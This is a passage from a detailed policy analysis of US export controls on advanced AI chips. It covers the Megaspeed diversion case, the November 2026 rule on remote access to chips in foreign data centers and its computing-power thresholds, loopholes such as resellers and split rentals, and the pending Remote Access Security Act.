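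Six weeks later, BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year for owners from every country, not only China. JD Supra connects the decision to President Trump's trade talks with President Xi, after which China suspended its newest limits on rare-earth exports. According to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025), the rule was due to return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless BIS acted.

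BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends the Affiliates Rule through January 10, 2027. As of December 2026, the rule therefore has no effect, but it will return in January if BIS does nothing. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 US organizations by two months from November 10. The matching dates suggest that the rule's return depends more on the trade talks than on how well it would work.

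BIS expected the first year of suspension to reduce license applications by about 245, according to Thomson Reuters' *BIS suspends 50% affiliate ownership rule*. This small number is a poor measure of the trade involved, because sellers seldom apply when BIS is likely to refuse.

### What Megaspeed bought, and who owns it

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is a difficult case for all these tests. Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. C4ADS (2026) gives the same dollar figure for 2022 to 2025.

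According to The Information, Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, allegedly acted as a broker who helped ship roughly 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to China through Chinese companies. This figure is not another estimate of Megaspeed's purchases, and adding the two sums could count some chips twice because nobody has established how far the shipments and purchases overlap.

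Megaspeed is registered in Singapore, so it passes a test based on incorporation, but its ownership is harder to follow. C4ADS describes a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China, but doesn't establish that they do. When *New York Times* reporters visited the Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. That resembles the third version of the invented chain, in which a lender and customer has influence that the share register doesn't show.

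Alibaba and other Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips in Southeast Asian data centers. This was generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was in China, its purchases of advanced AI chips had needed licenses since November 2023, even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

It is unclear whether some of the chips went to China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified substantially all of the chips, but it hasn't said how many it found in those warehouses. A later count also can't show where a chip was before it was counted.

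### The investigations

The dates below come mainly from a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) and from Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own, into possible false declarations about server purchases |
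| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officers inspect the company and interview Alice Huang; the Justice Department then takes over the criminal case |
| August 2025 | Alice Huang leaves Megaspeed |
| November 23, 2026 | BIS moves to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List |
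| December 8, 2026 | Prosecutors allege that defendants in the Supermicro case diverted servers for Megaspeed |

The case became widely known because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in November 2026 to an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but Singapore's government says its investigation of her has nothing to do with espionage. Jensen Huang resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened, according to Associated Press reporting relayed by Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that BIS posted its Megaspeed listing hours after he returned.

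Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." The EAR's definition of knowledge is wider than belief, because it includes awareness of a high probability. But *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the December charges don't accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

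The Entity List entry proves less than it may seem to. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the seven companies were involved, or would become involved, in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) observes that the rule doesn't state that any diversion took place. The main claims stand as follows:

| Claim | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported about $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Bloomberg's reporting; C4ADS gives the same sum | Well supported |
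| It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies | Press reports | Widely reported; generally legal if Megaspeed was not Chinese-owned |
| Its ultimate parent is in China | Directors' location, Alibaba's reported loan, owners who may have Chinese ties | Not established |
| About 50,000 of its chips went missing | Nvidia's audit in late 2025 | Nvidia now says it has identified nearly all of them |
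| The Supermicro defendants sent servers to China for it | Indictment | Alleged; Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Megaspeed denies smuggling |
| Alice Huang helped arrange $7.5 billion of shipments | Two people's accounts to The Information | Unconfirmed |

### What an ownership rule can do about such a buyer

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that it was also BIS's first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Registering a new company takes days, so a list that goes more than a year without an addition can't keep up.

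BIS had to name each of the seven companies because the Affiliates Rule is on hold. If the rule returns in January, exports to Megaspeed's majority-owned subsidiaries will need licenses even if BIS hasn't named them. Other companies that belong to Megaspeed's owners won't be covered unless BIS lists the owners too, because a 50% rule applies only to listed companies and the companies they own.

The December indictment describes a buyer that ownership tests would probably miss. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, the Chinese executive charged that day, used companies he controls to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. These customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military, according to *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026).

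According to Inquisitr's account of the indictment, the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked a broker to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. If the Japanese company was an independent business, tracing its shareholders would not have led to Megaspeed or China.

Checking who financed the purchases might have revealed the links to China. Prosecutors say Shao financed the purchases, and Alibaba's reported loan would have been a warning about Megaspeed itself. For orders above, say, 1,000 chips, BIS could require the buyer to name its larger owners, whoever is paying, any lender with a claim on the chips, and any customer who has reserved most of the capacity. Legitimate data center operators would object to revealing their customers to a supplier that may also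 be a competitor, so BIS should let them file the answers directly with the agency. Many of them have already given their banks much of the same information when borrowing to buy chips.

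## Renting restricted chips in data centers outside the United States

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without owning any. A cloud company in Malaysia or Japan buys the chips, installs them in a data center and rents them out by the hour or by the year. The customer's engineers upload their code and data, run their jobs and download the results. The chips stay at the address on the export papers and belong to the company that bought them, so checking their location or the buyer's ownership reveals nothing wrong. The arrangement was usually legal until November 2026.

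### Why renting was lawful

BIS regulates exports, and in opinions from 2009 and 2014 it held that using a computer remotely is not an export. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* connects this position to BIS's opinions about software. BIS saw no export when a company let foreigners use a program hosted on a US server, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. By the same reasoning, a chip is not exported to a customer who receives only its output.

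The distinction between exporting a good and providing remote access to it works for goods that people must hold to use, but it works badly for AI chips. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, require the chip itself, but that cloud access is enough for training frontier models, analyzing intelligence and most commercial work.

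BIS could have restricted remote access through conditions in its chip licenses, without changing its definition of an export. According to Tan, it had not used that power over foreign data centers. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to doing so. According to Hogan Lovells, it would have required buyers in certain transactions to certify that they wouldn't pass computing power to unapproved destinations, including by renting out their infrastructure.

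Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that remote access had been a "feature" of the earlier policy. Huang has a commercial interest in that view, but it has some support. Tan suggests that leaving the cloud open let US agencies observe Chinese AI work, protected American sales and preserved a threat that Washington could carry out only once. According to Stanciuc, the Commerce Department also drafted and then shelved rules on chip exports, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

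The policy changed after Chinese models improved. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models on benchmarks. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, and BIS's enforcement staff began their review of rentals abroad a few days later.

The new rule followed in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which also directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never seen this happen before. BIS must now interpret and enforce wording that other agencies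 chose.

### Who rented what

Tan describes two deals for which the number of chips is public. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. Buying the chips in eight-chip servers at $400,000 each would cost about $50,000 a chip, so Tencent was probably paying for several years of use.

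Alibaba and ByteDance rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their newest large language models. If these companies trained leading models there, distance from China must be less of an obstacle to training than ChinaTalk thought.

Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Much of the region's new capacity is already committed to Chinese customers under five- to seven-year contracts, so a new rule has to deal with existing agreements as well as future ones.

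### What section 744.24 requires

The November 2026 rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Under this section, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters to get a license for chips when they have "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data center where a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, will have "direct or indirect access" to a "significant" amount of computing power. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, and the data center can supply the power "to or for" the company. The rule does not change the definition of an export to include remote access, although some press summaries describe it that way.

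The license requirement applies to the data center. If an operator in Johor rents 400 B200s to a Chinese laboratory, then under a literal reading, a supplier who knows this needs a license for every advanced chip it sends to the building, including those meant for a Malaysian bank. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

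Section 744.24 covers the chips in entry 3A090 except high-bandwidth memory, the computers in 4A090, servers in related entries, and associated software and technology. Normally, a foreign-made product is exempt from the EAR if US-controlled parts make up a small enough share of its value, often 25% or less. The section removes this *de minimis* exemption when a company knows of a prohibited use, so the company can't then avoid the controls by building American chips into a larger foreign machine.

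Two data centers count as one if they are "linked", meaning that a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without this provision, an operator could get around the rule by splitting a customer's chips between two neighboring data centers.

The invented cases below show how the conditions combine.

| Case | TPP provided | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
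| A Japanese operator rents 300 B200s to a Chinese laboratory | 10.8 million | No |
| The same operator rents it 400 | 14.4 million | Yes |
| Two linked sites rent it 200 each | 14.4 million | Yes |
| One site rents 200 each to three unrelated Chinese companies | 21.6 million | Unclear |
| An operator bought 400 B200s for a local bank and now rents them to a Chinese laboratory | 14.4 million | Yes; the operator or whoever makes the transfer must apply |
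| A Chinese retailer uses 400 B200s to recommend products | 14.4 million | No, under the recommender exception |

BIS reviews applications case by case, so a license requirement here isn't a ban. It is unknown how many licenses BIS will grant or on what terms.

### How large is 12 million TPP?

The number of chips an operator can provide without a license is the threshold divided by the TPP of one chip, rounded down. For the H200, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the limit is 757 chips. Nvidia's NVL72 rack connects 72 B200-generation Blackwell chips as one machine. Each chip performs 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives 40,000 TPP per chip (5,000 × 8) and 2.88 million per rack.

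| Unit | TPP each | Most an operator can provide without a license |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 36,000 | 333 |
| NVL72 rack of B200-generation chips | 2,880,000 | 4 |

A small installation of 42 B200 servers is enough to pass the threshold. The servers draw about 600 kilowatts and cost about $17 million in total, at $400,000 each.

INF Tech's 2,300 chips total 83 million TPP at the server speed, or 92 million if they were in racks, which is seven or eight times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 chips total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the threshold. A supplier would need a license to send chips for either deal today if it knew who the tenant was.

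BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models, so it helps to compare the threshold with a training run. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of certain models, the numbers a model learns in training, if training took at least 10²⁶ operations. A chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic is its TPP divided by 16, and a reasonable assumption is that a large run achieves 40% of that speed:

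Time needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (TPP ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 0.4)

| Installation | TPP | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| INF Tech's chips | 83 million | 18 months |
| Tencent's chips | 540 million | 86 days |

Using 8-bit arithmetic throughout would halve these times, but training a model of that size on 333 B200s would still take too long to be useful. Tan similarly argues that INF Tech had enough chips to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train a new one, and suggests that BIS could examine only clusters big enough for frontier training.

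The low threshold still makes it harder to avoid a license by splitting a large rental among data centers. A customer who wants 15,000 B200s without a license would need 46 data centers with no links between them. If BIS set the limit at the size of Tencent's deal, two would be enough. But the lower limit also requires BIS to review many rentals that pose little danger by themselves. In January 2025, BIS set a small-order limit for other buyers in the AI Diffusion Rule that was more than twice as high. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that BIS saw no significant security risk in orders below that limit.

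The threshold is also based on computing speed, regardless of how long a company rents the chips. A company that rents 333 B200s all year gets 2.9 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold, while one that rents 400 for a weekend gets about 19,000 and exceeds it. A limit on chip-hours would match the amount of useful work more closely, but an exporter would have to predict the chip-hours before shipping the chips.

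### Per customer or per data center?

BIS applies the 12 million TPP threshold to one data center or a linked group of data centers. It doesn't add up what one customer rents around the world. A Chinese company that rents 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators is below the threshold at all ten.

It is less clear whether an operator must count its Chinese customers together toward the threshold. BIS refers to "an entity" when it describes the license requirement, but to "companies" when it describes data centers that later begin such a service. Among the law firms, Wiley Rein refers to computing power supplied to an entity, while Morrison Foerster refers to access by companies. The word "aggregate" in the threshold doesn't settle the question, because it could mean only that the operator adds up chips.

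An operator should add its customers' chips together until BIS clarifies this, since guessing wrong would hurt it much more than filing an application would. BIS also has reasons to prefer that reading, because a single company could otherwise appear as several tenants in one building. But the reading also covers a data center where 84 Chinese start-ups rent four B200s each, a total of 12.1 million TPP, even though none of them could train a large model. BIS could require operators to add up only the chips of customers that share an owner, a source of payment or a project. The current comment period is a good time to ask for this.

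### Existing rentals and the argument about the past

A buyer could easily avoid a license requirement that applied only at the time of sale by changing tenants afterwards. Section 744.24 therefore covers later changes of use. If a data center begins to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer needs a license, even if that party was not involved in the original purchase.

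Data centers that served such customers before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening their supply of new chips, presumably because continuing an existing service involves no new export or transfer. The threat is serious for an operator that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so for a company that built one cluster for one Chinese tenant and never intends to buy again. Even so, the deadline is stricter than the May guidance on Chinese-owned buyers, which let data centers keep using their chips, as NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted.

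BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones and writes that exporting advanced chips "for entities headquartered in" China already requires a license. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, and whether they are correct may depend on what "for" means. If it covers only chips delivered to a Chinese company, as the 2009 and 2014 opinions suggest, the rentals were lawful. If it also covers chips that a Malaysian operator bought to serve one Chinese tenant, some of the largest projects since November 2023 needed licenses that nobody requested.

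BIS has a reasonable argument about the most extreme cases, because a tenant that reserves a whole cluster for seven years is hard to tell apart from the cluster's end user. But BIS had published its view that supplying computing capacity fell outside the EAR, and companies were entitled to rely on that view.

The dispute could weaken the new rule. To get a license by February, an operator has to describe its existing service, and it may hesitate to apply if BIS could treat the description as an admission of past violations. BIS could promise not to use information from applications filed on time to penalize past rentals, except when operators lied about their customers or let chips leave the site.

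### The recommender exception

Online shops and social media companies use recommender systems to choose which products, posts or videos to show each user. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it doesn't see the same security threat in them. This leaves a large and mostly harmless trade unrestricted. The exemption could cover a lot of activity, since ranking videos is the core of ByteDance's business.

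The chips that rank videos can also train language models, so an operator that relies on the exception has to keep track of what its tenant runs. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, though they have the technical means. An operator could learn something about a workload from how busy the chips are, without reading any of the tenant's data. A deployed recommender answers many small requests, and its load rises and falls with the time of day, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy for weeks. But companies train recommenders too, so steady use would give the operator a reason to question the tenant but wouldn't prove that the tenant was training a language model.

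Honest use of the exception can also help a Chinese company train models. If ByteDance moves its recommenders to exempt chips in Malaysia, it frees chips in China for other work. BIS could limit this by capping each company's exempt capacity or by requiring operators to report that capacity.

### Other ways to control rentals

Governments have several alternatives to licensing the chips by end use. They differ mainly in who has to watch the customer.

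| Design | Who watches the customer | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on chip licenses | The buyer of the chips, on terms BIS sets | BIS can require records and audits | No effect where the sale needs no license |
| Know-your-customer duty | Every cloud company | Covers chips already installed | Shell companies and resellers |
| Limit on training workloads | The operator of the chips | Spares ordinary customers | The operator must inspect or infer what runs |
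| Ban on rentals to Chinese companies | The cloud company | No threshold to stay under | Customers can still hide who they are; blocks harmless uses |
| Ban on rentals to all foreign customers | The cloud company | Less need to trace Chinese ownership | Very large loss of trade and goodwill |

License conditions let BIS adapt the terms to the buyer. BIS already sets such a condition for H200s sold to China. Its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the company receiving the chips to run "rigorous" customer checks that prevent unauthorized remote access. In Malaysia, where most sales now need a license, BIS could add a cap on Chinese tenants and a right to see the rental records. In Japan, an ordinary buyer needs no license, so BIS could not impose these conditions on the sale. Section 744.24 is the better tool for a deal like Tencent's because it applies in every foreign country.

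A know-your-customer duty is the natural complement, because knowledge of the tenant triggers the license requirement. The November rule already calls on data centers to examine who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. A separate duty on cloud companies would apply even when no chip moves, but BIS's power to impose one abroad is doubtful. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House has passed, would give BIS that power.

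A limit on training workloads comes closest to targeting the activity BIS is worried about. An operator can estimate the size of a run without seeing the model by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they were busy. But developers can divide the work into stages. They might train a base model with one operator and improve it with another, so that each operator sees a job below the limit. The limit would also do little to stop people from running finished models, which BIS also considers dangerous.

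A complete ban on foreign customers would remove the need to decide which customers are Chinese, though Chinese companies could still rent chips through American ones. Tan expects such a ban to cause lost revenue, protests from industry and friction with other governments. It would also cut off hospitals in France along with the laboratories in Beijing that it is meant to stop. A ban limited to Chinese companies would be less drastic, but it would require the same identity checks as licensing without the information that license applications provide.

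### Split workloads, resellers and hosted models

A customer can stay below any threshold by dividing its rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would fit into seven unlinked data centers with at most 333 in each, while Tencent's would need the 46 mentioned above. Splitting the chips slows training somewhat, because chips that train one model constantly exchange data, and connections between cities are slower than those inside a building. It has little effect on running a finished model, since each site can handle requests by itself.

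If the customer connects the sites for a joint training run, they may become linked data centers, but the separate operators might never find out. Only a government could see all of the customer's rentals. BIS could require operators to report each rental above, say, 3 million TPP, or 83 B200s, and then total the reports by customer. This would exempt small customers and let BIS detect a customer who spreads rentals over dozens of sites.

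Resellers are a harder problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that different companies may own a data center, guard it, own its chips, run its digital security and use its computing power. A Singaporean reseller can rent 2,300 chips from their owner and sublet them to a company in Shanghai. The phrase "direct or indirect access" covers this arrangement, but the supplier is liable only if it had knowledge, and the reseller may be the only party that knows who the final customer is.

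The contract is a better source for that customer's identity than network addresses, because a virtual private network can make a login from Shanghai look as if it came from Singapore. At Tencent's price, 2,300 chips would cost $184 million, and a reseller normally needs a customer lined up before committing to that much. Operators could refuse any large reservation unless the reseller names the customers behind it and agrees to name new ones later. Resellers will object that an operator could then steal their customers, so an independent auditor or BIS could hold the names.

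The third way around the rule is to buy a model's answers instead of renting chips. A Chinese company can pay a foreign company that runs the model on its own B200s, and so benefit from the chips without choosing what they run. If BIS counts this as indirect access, every company that sells a hosted model would have to measure its Chinese customers' use in TPP, which would be difficult because thousands of customers share the same chips at any moment. If BIS doesn't count it, a foreign host could offer to customize a model for a Chinese customer and deliver the weights. The words "to or for" probably cover a model trained on commission, but they apply less clearly to one the host trains for itself and sells later. The November rule also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so BIS can no longer use that control when the finished model goes to China.

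BIS could separate these cases by who controls the computation. A service that lets the customer supply the code, the training data or the weights is a substitute for a chip and should count toward the threshold. If the customer only sends questions to a model that the host offers to everyone, the service is a different product, which the host can better control by limiting accounts and watching for bulk use.

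The same test would help with Chinese models that run abroad. A host that Moonshot pays to run its model is providing computing power for Moonshot, but a French company that downloads a published Chinese model and uses it to serve its own customers is not, at least on a natural reading, providing computing power for the model's developer.

### The first weeks

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary of the firm's work (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At Tencent's price of $80,000 per chip, that would pay for about 157,000 B200s, or 393,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 44% of the roughly 890,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent outside the United States.

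The amount of delayed business doesn't measure how much computing power China has lost. The business may resume once BIS issues licenses, contracts differ in length and price, and some customers may not be Chinese. The license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries also began on the same day and would have delayed many of the same projects by itself.

The other early reports show that companies reacted before BIS enforced anything. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean newspaper's report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and they have good reason to wait when a project's main tenant may have to leave in February.

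AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models inside China and run finished ones abroad. The threshold favors this because running a model is easier to spread across many small sites than training one. This shift would increase demand for chips within China, and so raise what buyers there will pay smugglers.

Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. A sale inside Malaysia or Singapore now needs a license unless the buyer is American, so the easiest lawful buyers are the big US cloud companies. An owner with loan payments due and few permitted buyers is also an obvious target for smugglers. BIS knows which data centers are affected only if they apply or report. It should collect the serial numbers of their chips before the February deadline, while most of the chips are still installed.

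## Renting restricted chips in data centers inside the United States

A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Malaysia can legally rent the same kind of chips in Texas from an American cloud company, and neither company needs a license.

### Why BIS cannot license a rental in Texas

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. When a B200 travels from a Taiwanese factory to a data center in Texas, its arrival is an import. A distributor's sale of the chip to Oracle is then a domestic sale, and a login from Beijing isn't an export either, so BIS never receives a license application that it could attach conditions to. Tan notes that this is true even if the American buyer is a subsidiary of a foreign company. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can also build its own data center in the United States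 and use it from abroad.

The November 2026 rule didn't change this. Morrison Foerster explains that section 744.24, the rule's control on data centers that serve Chinese customers, applies only to someone who exports, reexports or transfers chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule's target as remote computing through "data centers in third countries".

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover every item in the United States, including a chip in a Texas data center, but they do not control renting it out. As a narrow exception, the Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programs or military intelligence services, even when nothing is exported. A cloud company that knowingly trained a model for Chinese military intelligence could break those rules, but one that rents chips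 to ByteDance for a chatbot does not.

### What ByteDance's rentals could do

American data centers provide 13% of China's remote access, and ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's estimate for the end of 2026 is 60,000 Blackwells, with a range from 10,000 to 200,000, according to Rogelberg.

The table treats the chips as B200s and compares each figure with the 12 million TPP threshold for foreign data centers. The last column assumes that all the chips are in one cluster and run at 40% of their 16-bit speed.

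| Chips rented | TPP | Multiple of the foreign threshold | Time for a training run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 360 million | 30 | 129 days |
| 60,000 | 2.16 billion | 180 | 21 days |
| 200,000 | 7.2 billion | 600 | 6 days |

Even at the low figure, ByteDance could use the chips to train a very large model in a little over four months. But some of them may serve TikTok's American users. 凤凰网's *分析称字节跳动占用中国五分之一数据中心容量* (2026), a Chinese news report on ByteDance's data centers, says TikTok's US service runs in Oracle's data centers in Texas. ByteDance now owns only 19.9% of TikTok's US business, so chips used to recommend videos to Americans contribute little to Chinese AI development. If half of the 60,000 chips were used this way, the American share of China's remote access would fall from 13% to about 7%.

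The central estimate may be too low. Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis projects China's investment in American data center computing will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent agreed to pay in Japan, $20 billion would rent 250,000 chips, more than the top of the Center's range. But the projected total may include buildings, ordinary servers or payments due in later years, so the Center's estimate could still be right.

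Cloud companies' records could settle much of this, but as far as King knew in May 2026, the companies did not share such figures with the government.

### Making remote access a controlled act

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the acts that the statute lets the government control. The House-passed version defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location than the item's. The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

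The bill authorizes the government to extend existing controls to remote access, according to Baker McKenzie, but would not by itself stop any rental. BIS would first have to write a rule specifying which chips, customers and quantities need a license. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed but wouldn't need their approval.

The bill would extend the penalties for export violations to remote access. Under the current statute, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value of Tencent's contract would be $2.4 billion. Both the customer and the company providing access could be liable.

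The House text also covers access on a "negligent basis". The wording is odd because customers log in deliberately, but the drafters presumably meant a provider that fails to check its customer. Under the bill, this doesn't lower the standard of proof for a crime, but BIS would still need to specify what checks a provider must make to avoid negligence.

An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor, brought up the current version under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It passed by 369 votes to 22 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. On December 4, 2026, Nanos and colleagues still listed it among legislation to come. This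 Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill will have to start again if it hasn't passed both chambers by then.

Four senators, two from each party, have introduced a narrower bill with the same title, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The differences between the two bills matter to anyone drafting a rule under either one.

| Question | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
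| Whose access? | Any foreign person's | That of governments, people and companies from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including companies whose ultimate parent is there |
| From where? | Anywhere but the item's own location | Outside the United States only |
| To what? | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| By what means? | Any network connection | A cloud service on which customers run their own software |
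| What must Commerce find? | The use could pose a serious risk | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| When does the power end? | No fixed date | After ten years |

The Senate bill defines the customer better than the House bill does. A Chinese company's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware is generally not a "foreign person" under US export law, although its engineers in Beijing are. The Senate bill covers the subsidiary too, because it defines the customer by where the ultimate parent is headquartered. But it applies less clearly to a Chinese company that uses its own American data center, since that may not count as using a cloud service. The bill would also require Commerce to show that a danger had already appeared, which is a demanding standard for a control meant to prevent one. A combined bill could use the Senate's definition of the customer and the House's definitions of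 the connection and the risk.

### A duty to identify customers

A different approach is to require cloud companies to find out who their customers are, without requiring a license. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write such a rule because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also required cloud companies to report foreigners who train large models. Commerce proposed rules for both in January 2024.

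Under the proposal, American cloud companies would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment and contact details, and identified the people who owned it. They would also have reported training runs for large models that could help in cyberattacks. Commerce could have restricted accounts, but only after finding that a foreign person or country was involved in malicious cyber activity.

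President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order on identifying customers remained in effect. Commerce had not finished the rule by the spring of 2026, when ChinaTalk was still recommending one.

| | Remote Access Security Act | January 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | To let BIS refuse access to controlled items | To detect and stop foreign misuse of American cloud services |
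| Legal basis | A new export control power | Existing emergency economic powers |
| Effect on an honestly identified Chinese AI company | Could need a license | Could keep renting |
| Information collected | Whatever BIS requires later | Identity, ownership, payment and some training runs |
| Main weakness | Licenses depend on knowing who the customer is | Identification alone doesn't limit computing power |

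Identification and licensing work well together, but identification is useful even on its own because it would show whether ByteDance rents 10,000 chips or 200,000. That difference should affect how much Congress is willing to inconvenience other cloud customers.

### Whom to check, and above what size

The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of every size, even a student in Paris renting a web server, while a Chinese company could have tried to pass as American through a Delaware subsidiary. For AI chips, it makes more sense to ask every large customer, American or foreign, to name its ultimate parent company. Few customers rent hundreds of Blackwells, and a company spending that much can identify its owners. Tan mentions restricting access only to chips barred from export, which would not affect ordinary storage and video streaming.

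A limit on chip-hours is more practical here than in chip licensing because cloud companies already bill by the hour. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 31 million B200-hours. The 333 chips allowed under the foreign threshold would provide 2.9 million B200-hours in a year. If Congress or BIS set the annual reporting limit at that level, it would match the foreign threshold, and cloud companies would report a customer that had used about a tenth of the computing needed for such a run.

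This total should cover everything a customer rents from one cloud company, across all of that company's data centers. The government would then add up the reports from different companies. A customer that split 10,000 chips equally among five clouds would still use 17.5 million hours a year at each and appear in all five reports.

BIS could set a higher limit for licenses, in line with Tan's suggestion to review only frontier-scale clusters. Tan would combine this with strict identity checks for Entity List companies and their affiliates, and audits for customers above a computing threshold. Completing 10²⁶ operations in 180 days takes about 7,100 B200s, and BIS could use that number as the license threshold. That threshold would exempt most start-ups, but it would be 21 times the foreign limit of 333 chips, which would give Chinese companies a reason to move mid-sized projects to the United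 States.

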